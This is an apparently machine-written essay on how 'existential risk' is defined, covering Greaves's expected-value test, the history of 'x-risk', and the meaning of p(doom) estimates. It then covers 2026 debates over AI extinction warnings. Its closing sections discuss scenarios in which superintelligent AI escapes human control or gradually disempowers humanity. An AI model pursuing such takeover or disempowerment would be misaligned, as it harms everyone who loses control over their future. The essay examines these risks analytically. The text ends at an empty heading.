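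Most people's central example of an existential catastrophe, the quick extinction of humanity, needn't be an s-risk, because there is no astronomical suffering if nothing that can suffer takes our place. An s-risk that came about could be much worse than extinction. If we give extinction a value of 0 and the future we expect a value of 100, a universe full of torture might be worth −500. Both outcomes are called "existential", even though the difference in value between them would be larger than the difference between extinction and the future we expect.

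### Before or after the event?

Greaves tries to define exactly how large a loss must be to count as existential. She uses extinction as the benchmark, so an existential catastrophe is, roughly, any event about as bad as humanity dying out early, or worse. This assumes early extinction would be extremely bad, and she accepts that anyone who disagrees will need a different benchmark.

We could define an existential catastrophe by its actual outcome, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But then nobody could be sure at the time whether an event was an existential catastrophe. If a dictator takes over the world and there is a small chance that the regime will soon fall, there is the same small chance that the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe.

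This definition also counts some ordinary events as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help somebody across the road, the delay slightly changes which people are later born, and a century later one of them becomes a permanent world dictator. Your help would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, since it gives you no reason to stop helping people. You couldn't have predicted the result, and refusing to help could just as easily have produced a dictator.

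To exclude the good deed, it seems more natural to require that the loss was predictable than to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. Counting only that harm would exclude nearly everything, because even when a disaster kills billions of people, most of what makes it existential is the loss of the centuries that would have followed. Requiring predictability leads to a definition based on what we should expect beforehand.

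### Lost potential or lost expected value?

Most definitions, including Bostrom's and Ord's, refer to lost potential. Greaves considers whether we could measure potential by the best future still open to humanity, and gives an example where this fails. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so humanity has lost no potential in this sense, though its prospects are terrible. A more far-fetched difficulty is that hardly anything is impossible in quantum physics, so even after extinction there is a minute chance that random fluctuations will bring humanity back.

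It also doesn't help much to measure potential by how well things would go if humanity did its best from now on. We worry about a permanent tyranny precisely because we don't expect the people in charge to do their best.

Greaves concludes that "lost potential", properly understood, is another name for lost expected value. Let *E* be the expected value of the future before the event, *E*ₐ its expected value given the event, and *E*ₓ its value if humanity immediately and painlessly died out. The event is an existential catastrophe if

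*E* − *E*ₐ > α(*E* − *E*ₓ),

where α is whatever we count as a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The tyranny with a 1 per cent chance of escape passes either way, provided that life under it is worth little, because it destroys about 99 per cent of the expected value.

The comparison with extinction on the right-hand side excludes anything that doesn't depend on humanity, such as the happiness of aliens we never meet. Without it, a universe with enough happy aliens would make the end of humanity look like a small fractional loss.

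### Whose probabilities?

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people disagree about those. It would be a mistake to use whatever probabilities someone happens to have in mind. Greaves points out that a bad day might make a person gloomy about humanity's future without being an existential catastrophe.

A better choice is the probability that the available evidence supports. To illustrate, Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has used advanced AI to make itself impossible to remove. Only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. When the public later discovers the truth, the expected value of the future, judged by the public's evidence, falls to almost nothing. If we simply compare expected value before and after the discovery, the discovery itself is an existential catastrophe. It seems more accurate to say that the catastrophe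 happened when the regime took over.

Greaves gets this result by asking what the event would cause. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Similarly, discovering that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery causes no great loss. This way of calculating probabilities is called "imaging", and philosophers use it in decision theory to separate what an action causes from what it is merely evidence for.

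We could also use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The chance of overthrowing the regime was tiny as soon as it had secured its position, so the catastrophe happened then. But these can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event could change that. Greaves has in mind the sort of chance President Kennedy meant when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". It isn't clear which science should supply such chances, so she slightly prefers to use evidence.

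The choice of evidence also poses a problem. If a permanent tyranny had taken over in 2010 and everybody had known it since, our probabilities in 2023 would already reflect the takeover, so it would no longer lower the expected value of anything. The obvious solution is to use the evidence people had just before the takeover. Greaves thinks either approach is defensible.

### A collapse with a 70 per cent chance of recovery

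Suppose a war and the famine after it kill 90 per cent of the world's population. About 800 million people survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. The evidence supports a 70 per cent chance that their descendants will rebuild an advanced civilisation with prospects as good as ours. If they don't, humanity stays at subsistence level until it dies out.

This is a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds above. Whether it is an existential one depends on the definition:

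- Judged afterwards, there is a 30 per cent chance that it is existential, and the survivors may never find out.
- Judged by the best future still possible, it isn't existential, because a full recovery remains possible.
- Judged by expected value, it destroys about 30 per cent of the future, which is below both of Greaves's suggested fractions, so it isn't existential.

The last answer treats a future without recovery as worth almost nothing, and ignores the 7.2 billion deaths because they are few compared with all the people who might live later. It also depends on the chance of recovery:

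| Chance of recovery | Expected loss | Existential at 50%? | Existential at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Turchin and Denkenberger's guess) | 10% | No | No |
| 70% | 30% | No | No |
| 40% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 5% | 95% | Yes | Yes |

Now suppose the survivors carry a new, undetected disease that will make cities impossible. The evidence still supports a 70 per cent chance of recovery, but the objective chance is only 5 per cent. The collapse was therefore an existential catastrophe from the start on the objective view, but not on the evidential view. When doctors identify the disease, the expected value of the future falls from 70 to 5 on a scale where the original future was worth 100, a loss of 93 per cent of what was left. On Greaves's preferred approach, the doctors' discovery isn't a catastrophe, since it doesn't cause the disease. The disease is what ruined humanity's prospects, and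 we might miss it if we classified only the war.

Recovery also requires more than rebuilding factories. If the new civilisation were only half as likely as ours to have a good long future, because it was more warlike or had fewer resources, a 70 per cent chance of rebuilding would preserve 35 per cent of the original expected value. The expected loss of 65 per cent would make the collapse existential under the 50 per cent threshold.

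Whether the collapse passes Greaves's test also depends on ethics. If only people alive now count, the deaths alone amount to 90 per cent of the harm of extinction, and the survivors' lives also become much worse. The collapse then passes the test at either fraction, whatever happens to later generations.

### Is "unrecoverable" a matter of degree?

One could object that these lines are arbitrary. A 50 per cent line makes a collapse existential if the chance of recovery is 49 per cent but not if it is 51 per cent, though the two are almost equally bad. Greaves accepts that the fraction is vague and thinks it should be, since the concept is vague too.

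Vagueness alone isn't a serious problem, since we can talk usefully about tall people without setting a minimum height. A greater worry is that using a cut-off to decide what to prevent can lead to bad decisions. If humanity suffers three collapses in a row, each with a 70 per cent chance of recovery, it has only a 34 per cent chance of getting through all of them. Together the collapses destroy about two-thirds of humanity's expected future, but none of them counts as existential by itself.

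Fractions can also put losses in the wrong order. Suppose a disaster cuts humanity's chance of a great future from 95 per cent to 65 per cent. Humanity has lost about a third of its expected value, which is not existential on either line. In a more dangerous world, a disaster cuts the chance from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. This 60 per cent loss is existential at the 50 per cent line, although the drop of 30 percentage points in the safer world destroys five times as much expected value.

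It is therefore better to choose between policies by estimating the expected loss directly. A sharp category is still useful for describing the final outcome, with probabilities for everything that might lead to it. In most cases that matter, "humanity never recovers" is either true or false, even if nobody can yet say which, and extinction is even more clear-cut. The collapse above may not be an existential catastrophe, but it creates a 30 per cent existential risk, and work that makes recovery more likely reduces that risk.

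This matters for deciding what to fund. Suppose that such a collapse has a 5 per cent chance of happening this century, and that stores of seeds, tools and technical manuals would raise the chance of recovery from 70 to 80 per cent. The stores would reduce total existential risk by half a percentage point, as much as a programme that cut the risk of outright extinction by half a point. But a funder who classified the collapse as merely global, and supported only projects against "existential catastrophes", would reject the stores.

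## 2005–2022: How "x-risk" came into wider use

Most people who talk about existential risk have never had to choose between defining it as lost potential and defining it as lost expected value. They picked up the term, often shortened to "x-risk", from research institutes, donors, popular books or each other. Over the same years, journalists and politicians increasingly described things as "existential", from climate change to baseball's troubles. That makes it hard to tell how much the term spread because of Bostrom's idea and how much because the word "existential" had become fashionable.

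### From a headline to a book title

Bostrom announced his paper on a mailing list for the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, in 2001, the year before he published it. At first, people in these circles wrote "existential risk" out in full. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the full phrase in his subject line when he emailed his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* to several transhumanist and AI lists (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*).

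The oldest use of the abbreviation listed in the *x-risk* entry on Word Spy, a website about new words, is a headline from 8 September 2007, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*. It was published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom chaired. In the talk he says only "existential risks", so whoever wrote the headline probably added the abbreviation. They didn't explain it, which suggests that the site's readers already knew it and that somebody had used it earlier.

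Where the X comes from is unclear. Wiktionary lists *x-risk* as an initialism of "existential risk", but neither word begins with X. The letter may stand for the sound at the start of "existential". Another guess is that it comes from the box that Bostrom marked X in his 2002 grid, but neither Word Spy nor Wiktionary mentions the grid.

By 2012 people were using the abbreviation on LessWrong, a discussion site. Bloom and colleagues trace the site's interest in existential risk to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. In a post from November of that year, Luke Muehlhauser wrote about people who want to reduce "x-risk", in quotation marks, because it would be "epic and cool" or because they like the community already doing it. Elsewhere in the post he used the term without quotation marks, when he considered whether AI was "the most pressing x-risk".

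The word appeared in newspapers and magazines a little later. In September 2014, *The Chronicle of Higher Education* quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his efforts to "push this X-risk ecosystem forward". In August 2015, Dylan Matthews of Vox reported from EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and told readers that existential risks were also called X-risks. He worried most about pandemics, but found that almost everybody else there wanted to talk about AI.

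In 2020 the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan used the abbreviation in the title of a book, *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*. Moynihan explains in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old, and his book's title applies a word from this century to all of that history.

These uses all come from a small group of people or from reporters quoting them. Even Moynihan worked with Bostrom's institute, according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. The uses also mostly concern extinction. Word Spy defines an x-risk as a danger that could lead to human extinction, and Matthews explained the idea in terms of extinction too. So as the abbreviation reached new readers, it lost the half of Bostrom's definition that distinguishes "x-risk" from "extinction risk".

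### Institutes, donors and books

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. The institute blamed the closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. Its early work associated the term with a respected university. Two months after the institute opened, Bostrom (2006) defined existential risk for readers of the World Economic Forum's annual publication, an audience very different from the Extropians. In July 2008 he and Ćirković organised a four-day conference in Oxford, with sessions on nuclear terrorism, asteroids and superintelligent machines. IEET's *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008) described CNN's coverage of the conference as "extraordinarily warm".

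Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which put the term in its name. Tallinn helped start both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and was giving about $500,000 a year to research by 2014, according to the *Chronicle* article. The organisations shared people as well as money. When a TED talk by Bostrom about AI went online, CSER introduced him as the director of the Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to CSER. Because the same few people were involved in all three institutes, somebody who came across the term at each of them might have mistakenly thought that three independent groups had adopted it.

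The effective altruism movement brought many more people to the subject. Its members try to do the most good with their money or careers, so they need to compare very different causes. Bostrom's argument gave them a reason to rank reducing existential risk far above other causes. He had already presented it to donors at the event where he gave the 2006 talk. He described an experiment in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil and only $88 to save 200,000. He compared this to the neglect of existential risk and recommended that the philanthropists present keep it in mind.

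Beard and Torres associate the growth of effective altruism after 2009 with a significant increase in interest in and support for existential risk studies. The Future of Humanity Institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, recommended granting the institute up to about £13.4 million over three years, though much of it depended on whether the institute could hire enough people. The funder had adopted the vocabulary by then. Its published notes of a conversation with Bostrom (Open Philanthropy, 2015) include a heading about research that might increase existential risk.

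The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and ethics, mocked the writer Michael Anissimov for asking his readers to give at least 5 per cent of their income to existential risk reduction, or to find a job in it if they wished "to make their lives actually mean something". The journal joked that nobody would have expected becoming an existentialist to give life meaning. One of Anissimov's commenters compared him to Harold Camping, a preacher who predicted the end of the world.

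Two books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), reached far more readers than the institutes' papers. Both authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. *Superintelligence* is about how a machine much more intelligent than humans might come about and why it would be hard to control. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) credits the two books with bringing the field's ideas to a broader audience. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many readers picked up the term "x-risk" or what they thought it meant.

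### Existential for whom?

The *Oxford English Dictionary*, as quoted in Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015), defines "existential" literally as "of or pertaining to existence". An existential threat is then a threat to the existence of something, and the speaker has to say what. In Bostrom's usage, it is always humanity.

Wiktionary's entry for *existential risk* gives both senses. The general one is a risk that could destroy or permanently damage an entity, and the examples are about business. In 2019 a software developer wrote that two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max posed "as close to an existential risk as you can get" for an industry that depends on the appearance of total safety. Tesla faced existential risks, according to a 2020 headline. Both uses are correct, since a company can cease to exist. The general sense resembles Bostrom's in that permanent damage is enough, but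 his concerns humanity as a whole, for which Tesla's bankruptcy would be a small event.

Complaints about the adjective came early. In *Existential threat*, The Spectator's language columnist, Dot Wordsworth (2015), called "existential threat" a cliché and pointed out that its grammar is odd, since it is supposed to mean a threat to existence, but an Islamist threat isn't a threat to Islamists. In two of her examples, we can still tell whose existence is in danger. One journalist wrote that Islamic fanatics posed no existential threat "as did Hitler's Germany", and a letter to *The Times* called the ideology behind a terrorist attack an existential threat to Islam. But when another journalist mentioned "the existential threat of global warming", Wordsworth couldn't tell whose existence was meant, and thought the phrase had come to mean simply a deadly threat.

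She also dates the word's arrival in English to 1941, which can't be right for the adjective, because English speakers have used "existential" for anything to do with existence since the late 1600s. The 1941 date is for "existentialism", the philosophy. According to Grist, an American environmental magazine, people began to pair "existential" with "threat" only near the end of the twentieth century, and the phrase became more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

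"Existential crisis" has drifted in another direction. An Oxford University Press blog post (2024) collected *New York Times* headlines about existential crises in Iowa, *Monday Night Football*, law schools and married motherhood. These are identity crises rather than threats to survival: an institution's purpose has become unclear, much as a person's might. The post presents this usage as no cause for concern. Candid Camera's *Roll Over Kierkegaard, It's All 'Existential'* (2022) is more critical, and its examples include a *Scientific American* warning that wildfires had put giant sequoias at "existential risk", the same phrase Bostrom used about humanity.

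On 2 December, in *Dictionary.com Names "Existential" 2019 Word of the Year* (2019), Dictionary.com announced its choice, citing reasons unrelated to Bostrom or the institutes. The site chose the word partly because people kept looking it up. Searches rose by 179 per cent after the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders called climate change an existential crisis in February, and by more than 1,000 per cent in June, when Joe Biden called President Trump "literally an existential threat to America". The editors also had in mind gun violence and Forky, a plastic spork in the film *Toy Story 4* who believes he is rubbish and has to be persuaded that he is a toy. John Kelly, the site's senior research editor, told reporters that the word captured a sense of "grappling with our survival, both literally and figuratively", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dictionary.com chooses 'existential'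 as word of the year* (2019).

The two senses caused confusion in discussions of climate change. By 2020 Biden, Elizabeth Warren and the UN secretary-general had all called it an existential threat. CSER's *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?* contrasts this usage with researchers' narrower meaning. A politician who uses the phrase may mean that low-lying countries will vanish, that civilisation is in danger, or only that the problem is extremely serious. A researcher who replies that climate change probably isn't an existential risk can seem to be playing it down, even if they expect hundreds of millions of people to suffer from it.

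### What people have counted

No one seems to have counted uses of "x-risk" itself, but three sources have tracked related phrases. The GDELT Project's *We're Talking More And More About 'Existential Threats' Since 2014* measures airtime on American television news, Grist charted Google searches, and Jehn and colleagues searched a database of academic publications.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
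|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT Project | Airtime mentioning "existential threat" on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News | From July 2009 | Steady rise from 2014 |
| Grist | Google searches for "existential threat" | 2010–2020 | Rise |
| Jehn and colleagues | Research documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 2010–2023 | From about 10 a year to more than 150 |

The television figures start to climb in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the *Chronicle* printed "X-risk". But much of the early airtime was about terrorism by Islamic State, which the media covered heavily that year, so the rise can't all be attributed to Bostrom's book about AI.

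The academic count is closer to the subject, but the phrase "existential risk" caused problems there too. The search returned 3,437 documents, of which Jehn and colleagues selected 1,105 for their review. They dropped several groups of papers as irrelevant, including some in which the existential risk was a patient's illness. They also dropped papers that shared too few references with the others, so we can't assume that every paper they removed used the phrase differently. The yearly totals still include some irrelevant papers. A separate collection, in which researchers labelled relevant papers by hand, shows the same upward trend, so the growth is probably real. The count ends in 2023, when public debate about AI had begun to draw in many more people.

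### Why it spread

People have suggested several reasons for the term's success, and nobody has tested any of them properly. What follows is therefore partly conjecture.

Brevity explains why people who already said "existential risk" every day would shorten it to "x-risk", but not why they needed to say it so often or why anyone else started to. "X-risk" has two syllables and "existential risk" has five. In a comment on the EA Forum, Kristoffersson called "existential risk reduction" specific but "quite a mouthful" and wished for something shorter.

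A single label for many hazards was useful to researchers and donors because it let them ask which hazard deserved the most effort. Bostrom acknowledged in his 2006 talk that it might seem weird to list nuclear war alongside the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody turns off. Muehlhauser's case for prioritizing AI risk depends on the shared category, because he argues in part that reducing the risk from AI could reduce all the other existential risks, but not the other way round. The *'x-risk' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, puts papers on machine intelligence next to a study of how the Aum Shinrikyo cult made chemical and biological weapons.

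Because the label is broad, people also apply it to risks that aren't existential. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the 'existential risks' category* includes a February 2007 post about nuclear terrorism, which could kill a great many people but is very unlikely to end humanity's future. The foundation may have added the category later, so this isn't good evidence of how people used the phrase in 2007.

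The argument that institutions and money spread these terms is strongest for "x-risk" itself, because almost every early use traces back to the same people. That connection doesn't show that money made the word popular. Donors probably picked up a word that researchers already used, which then probably gave researchers who wanted grants a reason to keep using it.

But institutions can't fully explain why "existential risk" spread, because Bostrom's 2008 book and the Oxford conference promoted "global catastrophic risk" too. That term covers more hazards, and its abbreviation, GCR, is even shorter on paper than "x-risk". Yet Jehn and colleagues found that almost nobody uses it except researchers who work on such disasters, while people in many fields use "existential risk" to mean many different things. The most likely reason is that the public already knew the word "existential". Anyone who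 has heard of an existential threat can guess what "existential risk" means, even if they guess wrong, whereas "global catastrophic risk" sounds like insurance jargon.

This comparison may overstate the spread of Bostrom's term, because some writers may have arrived at the same phrase independently and used it for a different purpose. A financial writer who says that Tesla faces existential risk, for example, may never have heard of Bostrom and could have adapted the phrase from "existential threat."

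### A separate acronym for extinction

In an October 2022 EA Forum post, *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*, Charlie Guthmann (2022) suspected that people sometimes say "x-risk" when they mean extinction risk because they want a short term. He suggested abbreviating extinction risk as "e-risk", "d-risk" (for death or disappearance) or "a-risk" (for annihilation), but noted that "e-risk" could be confusing because "existential" also begins with an E.

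Some of the people who replied to the post were confused about the term themselves. One asked what was wrong with "x-risk", which seemed well established, and another had to explain that it covers more than extinction. A third wanted "x-risk" to keep meaning extinction risk and "doom" to cover everything else as well. They then edited their comment to admit that they had shared the confusion the post was about, and proposed "ex-risk" for existential risk instead. Another commenter liked using "x-risk" for extinction, partly because the X is audible in the word.

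Other people objected to the whole plan. One thought acronyms too often create needless barriers for newcomers. Another saw a separate name as a bid for attention. If extinction is only one kind of existential risk, this person argued, naming it separately would make it seem more important than it is. Someone replied that an abbreviation might just make things clearer, and that clarity could be worth some extra attention on extinction.

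The commenters also disagreed about how to classify examples. One classed an extinction that spared us a terrible future as an extinction risk but not an existential one. Another thought it was both, and the first then noticed that this would make it an existential risk we should want to *increase*. The reply was that we could never be certain enough about the future to act on that.

None of the proposed abbreviations seems to have caught on. Guthmann's diagnosis may still have been right, because people who meant extinction wrote "x-risk" even though the plain phrase "extinction risk" was available throughout.

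## 2023–2026: AI brings existential risk into public debate

The best-known public warning about existential risk from AI uses the plainer word "extinction". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

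The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to discuss. They wrote in their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it.

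People who discussed the statement often returned to the word "existential". In the announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped the statement would bring "AI x-risk" further into accepted debate. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that sceptics doubted AI was mature enough to be an "existential threat". The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* described existential risks as threats to humanity as a species, then listed dangers that could wipe out "most or all" of the human race. The difference between most and all matters under the strict definition because humanity could still have a future if some people survived.

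The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war caused a different misunderstanding. Within days of signing, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics, which he considered "a really low bar", and he admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction". Other signatories may have read it the same way, so we can't assume that everyone on the list thought AI might cause human extinction.

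### What p(doom) measures

P(doom) is somebody's estimate of the probability that AI will cause "doom". The shorthand started among LessWrong users and AI researchers and became widely known in 2023. People define doom differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses p(doom) in its main text for the risk of human extinction from losing control of a superintelligence, but in a footnote for the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

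The table below gives four estimates. The first three come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The last comes from a large 2023 survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None reported |
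| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% (median) | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None |

Amodei's 25 per cent is his estimate of the chance that things go really badly, which could happen without anybody dying. It is therefore compatible with almost any view about extinction, and doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger.

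The survey figure has a similar problem, because the question combined two outcomes. A researcher who gave extinction a 1 per cent chance and permanent disempowerment a 15 per cent chance would answer 16 per cent, as would one who gave the reverse. The mean answer was 16.2 per cent, over three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4 per cent from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and describes it as the risk of extinction within 100 years. That figure appears to come from another question in the same survey. If so, the description leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered.

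Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2 per cent chance, an unrecoverable collapse with survivors 3 per cent, and permanent disempowerment 15 per cent. If only one of these can happen, the forecaster's p(doom) is 2 per cent counting extinction alone, 5 per cent counting collapse as well, and 20 per cent counting all three. Two forecasters who agree on all three probabilities could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of ten because they define doom differently.

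Estimates also depend on the period they cover. A 10 per cent risk in every decade would add up to about 65 per cent over a century. Some estimates may also be conditional on somebody building superintelligence. A person who sees a 50 per cent chance of that, and a 40 per cent chance of doom if it happens, could honestly report either 40 per cent or 20 per cent.

Even a precisely defined p(doom) leaves out a lot. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that scenarios with the same p(doom) can have very different effects on economic growth and social welfare. It splits p(doom) into four component probabilities. Estimates of each would make it easier to see where people disagree, but nobody seems to have asked experts for them.

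Published lists of estimates also aren't very reliable. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Hinton's figure as about 50 per cent, far above the 10 to 20 per cent that Axios reports. The figure given for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is 99 per cent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 99.9 per cent in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and 99.99 per cent in Axios. The chance of escaping doom is a hundred times higher on the first of these figures than on the last.

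*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, which explains part of the disagreement. This doesn't show that the more worried experts are right, because although studying the arguments may persuade people, those who already find them persuasive are also more likely to study them. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". A gut feeling of 10 per cent from somebody who knows the field is still some evidence that the risk isn't one in a million, but the difference between 10 and 20 per cent probably means very little.

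### September 2026

These figures reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 110 million views within about a day, by Axios's count.

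Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (getting it to do what its makers intend) and was not clearly on track to have one.

Coxon said that extinction *could* happen in about four years but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for ten years. Both were talking about future systems. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints posts in which Hubinger calls the risk from present models low and says he is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction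 right now, because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart humans to that degree.

Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, then wrote that AI developers think their technology might lead to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes this alongside the other posts. Like the second half of Bostrom's definition, the words in brackets include outcomes that people survive. But the 2023 survey specified that disempowerment was similar to extinction in being permanent and severe. Marks doesn't specify what makes an outcome "similarly bad", so a reader might think of a permanent dictatorship or of a war that kills a billion people.

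The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, distinguished more carefully between loss of control and mass death. He expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment. If that happened, he wrote, "most people could die". He thus presented mass death as a possible consequence of losing control, and referred to most people rather than everyone.

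Many commentators questioned the motives behind the posts. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and according to Axios, people widely described Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Anthropic declined to comment. It would be strange marketing for a company's own researcher to say that it has no plan for controlling its future product, but warning of enormous danger also makes the product sound very powerful.

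Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained instead that Coxon failed to say what we should do about it. This is a little unfair, because his posts called for agreements between American companies to slow down, suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, and urged researchers to demand different conditions. He didn't explain how a ban would work, which may be what Forlini wanted.

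Axios compared the warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison leaves out a difference in evidence, since engineers can estimate aircraft safety from millions of flights, but nobody has any record of superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate still isn't reassuring, because the vagueness of the figure would not be a reason to board a plane said to have *very roughly* a one in ten chance of crashing.

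The news coverage also mixed up the categories. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, William Broad and Metz give Ord's estimate of one in 30 as the chance that a pandemic wipes out most human life, but his estimate is for existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed most people would count towards that figure only if humanity never recovered, so Ord's estimate for such a pandemic could be much higher. They also describe the threat as "low, if not zero", which is an odd description of a 3 per cent chance of existential catastrophe.

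Politicians responded within weeks. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Amodei called on developers to slow but not stop the most advanced work, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him publicly. President Trump opposed slowing down.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Coxon and Hubinger were mainly worried about one superintelligence, or a few, escaping human control. Other researchers think humanity could lose its future without that happening. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" for the familiar scenario, in which an advanced AI takes over abruptly and humanity dies out or never recovers. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and make each other worse.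 For example, manipulation might weaken trust in elections and the press while automation destabilises the economy and insecure software spreads through essential services. Society becomes more fragile until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's distinction gives a reason to treat present harms and existential risk as connected subjects. If disinformation weakens the institutions that would handle a later crisis, then reducing disinformation also reduces existential risk. But almost any social problem weakens society a little, so this argument can easily be applied too broadly. It is harder to show that AI's harms would reinforce each other faster than people could repair the damage, and that the resulting collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from combinations of war, plague and economic ruin.

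*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slow route to existential catastrophe with no final collapse. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions depend less on human cooperation and have less reason to serve human interests.

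The process could then reinforce itself. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens, so it may pass laws that favour those companies, making them richer and more influential. People might keep the right to vote and still have little power over anything important, even if no AI rebelled or wanted power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the paper's observation that the danger may come from several social systems, "each individually moving away from human influence and control".

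This would be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense if humanity could never regain its influence, even if people stayed alive and comfortable. Someone whose p(doom) covers only extinction wouldn't count it. Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). He argues that humanity could lose all its power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually, and that this may be more likely than not.

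One objection is that people can take back power they have delegated, as when shareholders replace managers or voters change the law. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because humans may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. We would have to show how all three could fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a plausible reason to think they would weaken, since the people who benefit from the new arrangement would also gain more power to protect it, but it is much harder to show that they would fail permanently.

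### Degrees of lost control

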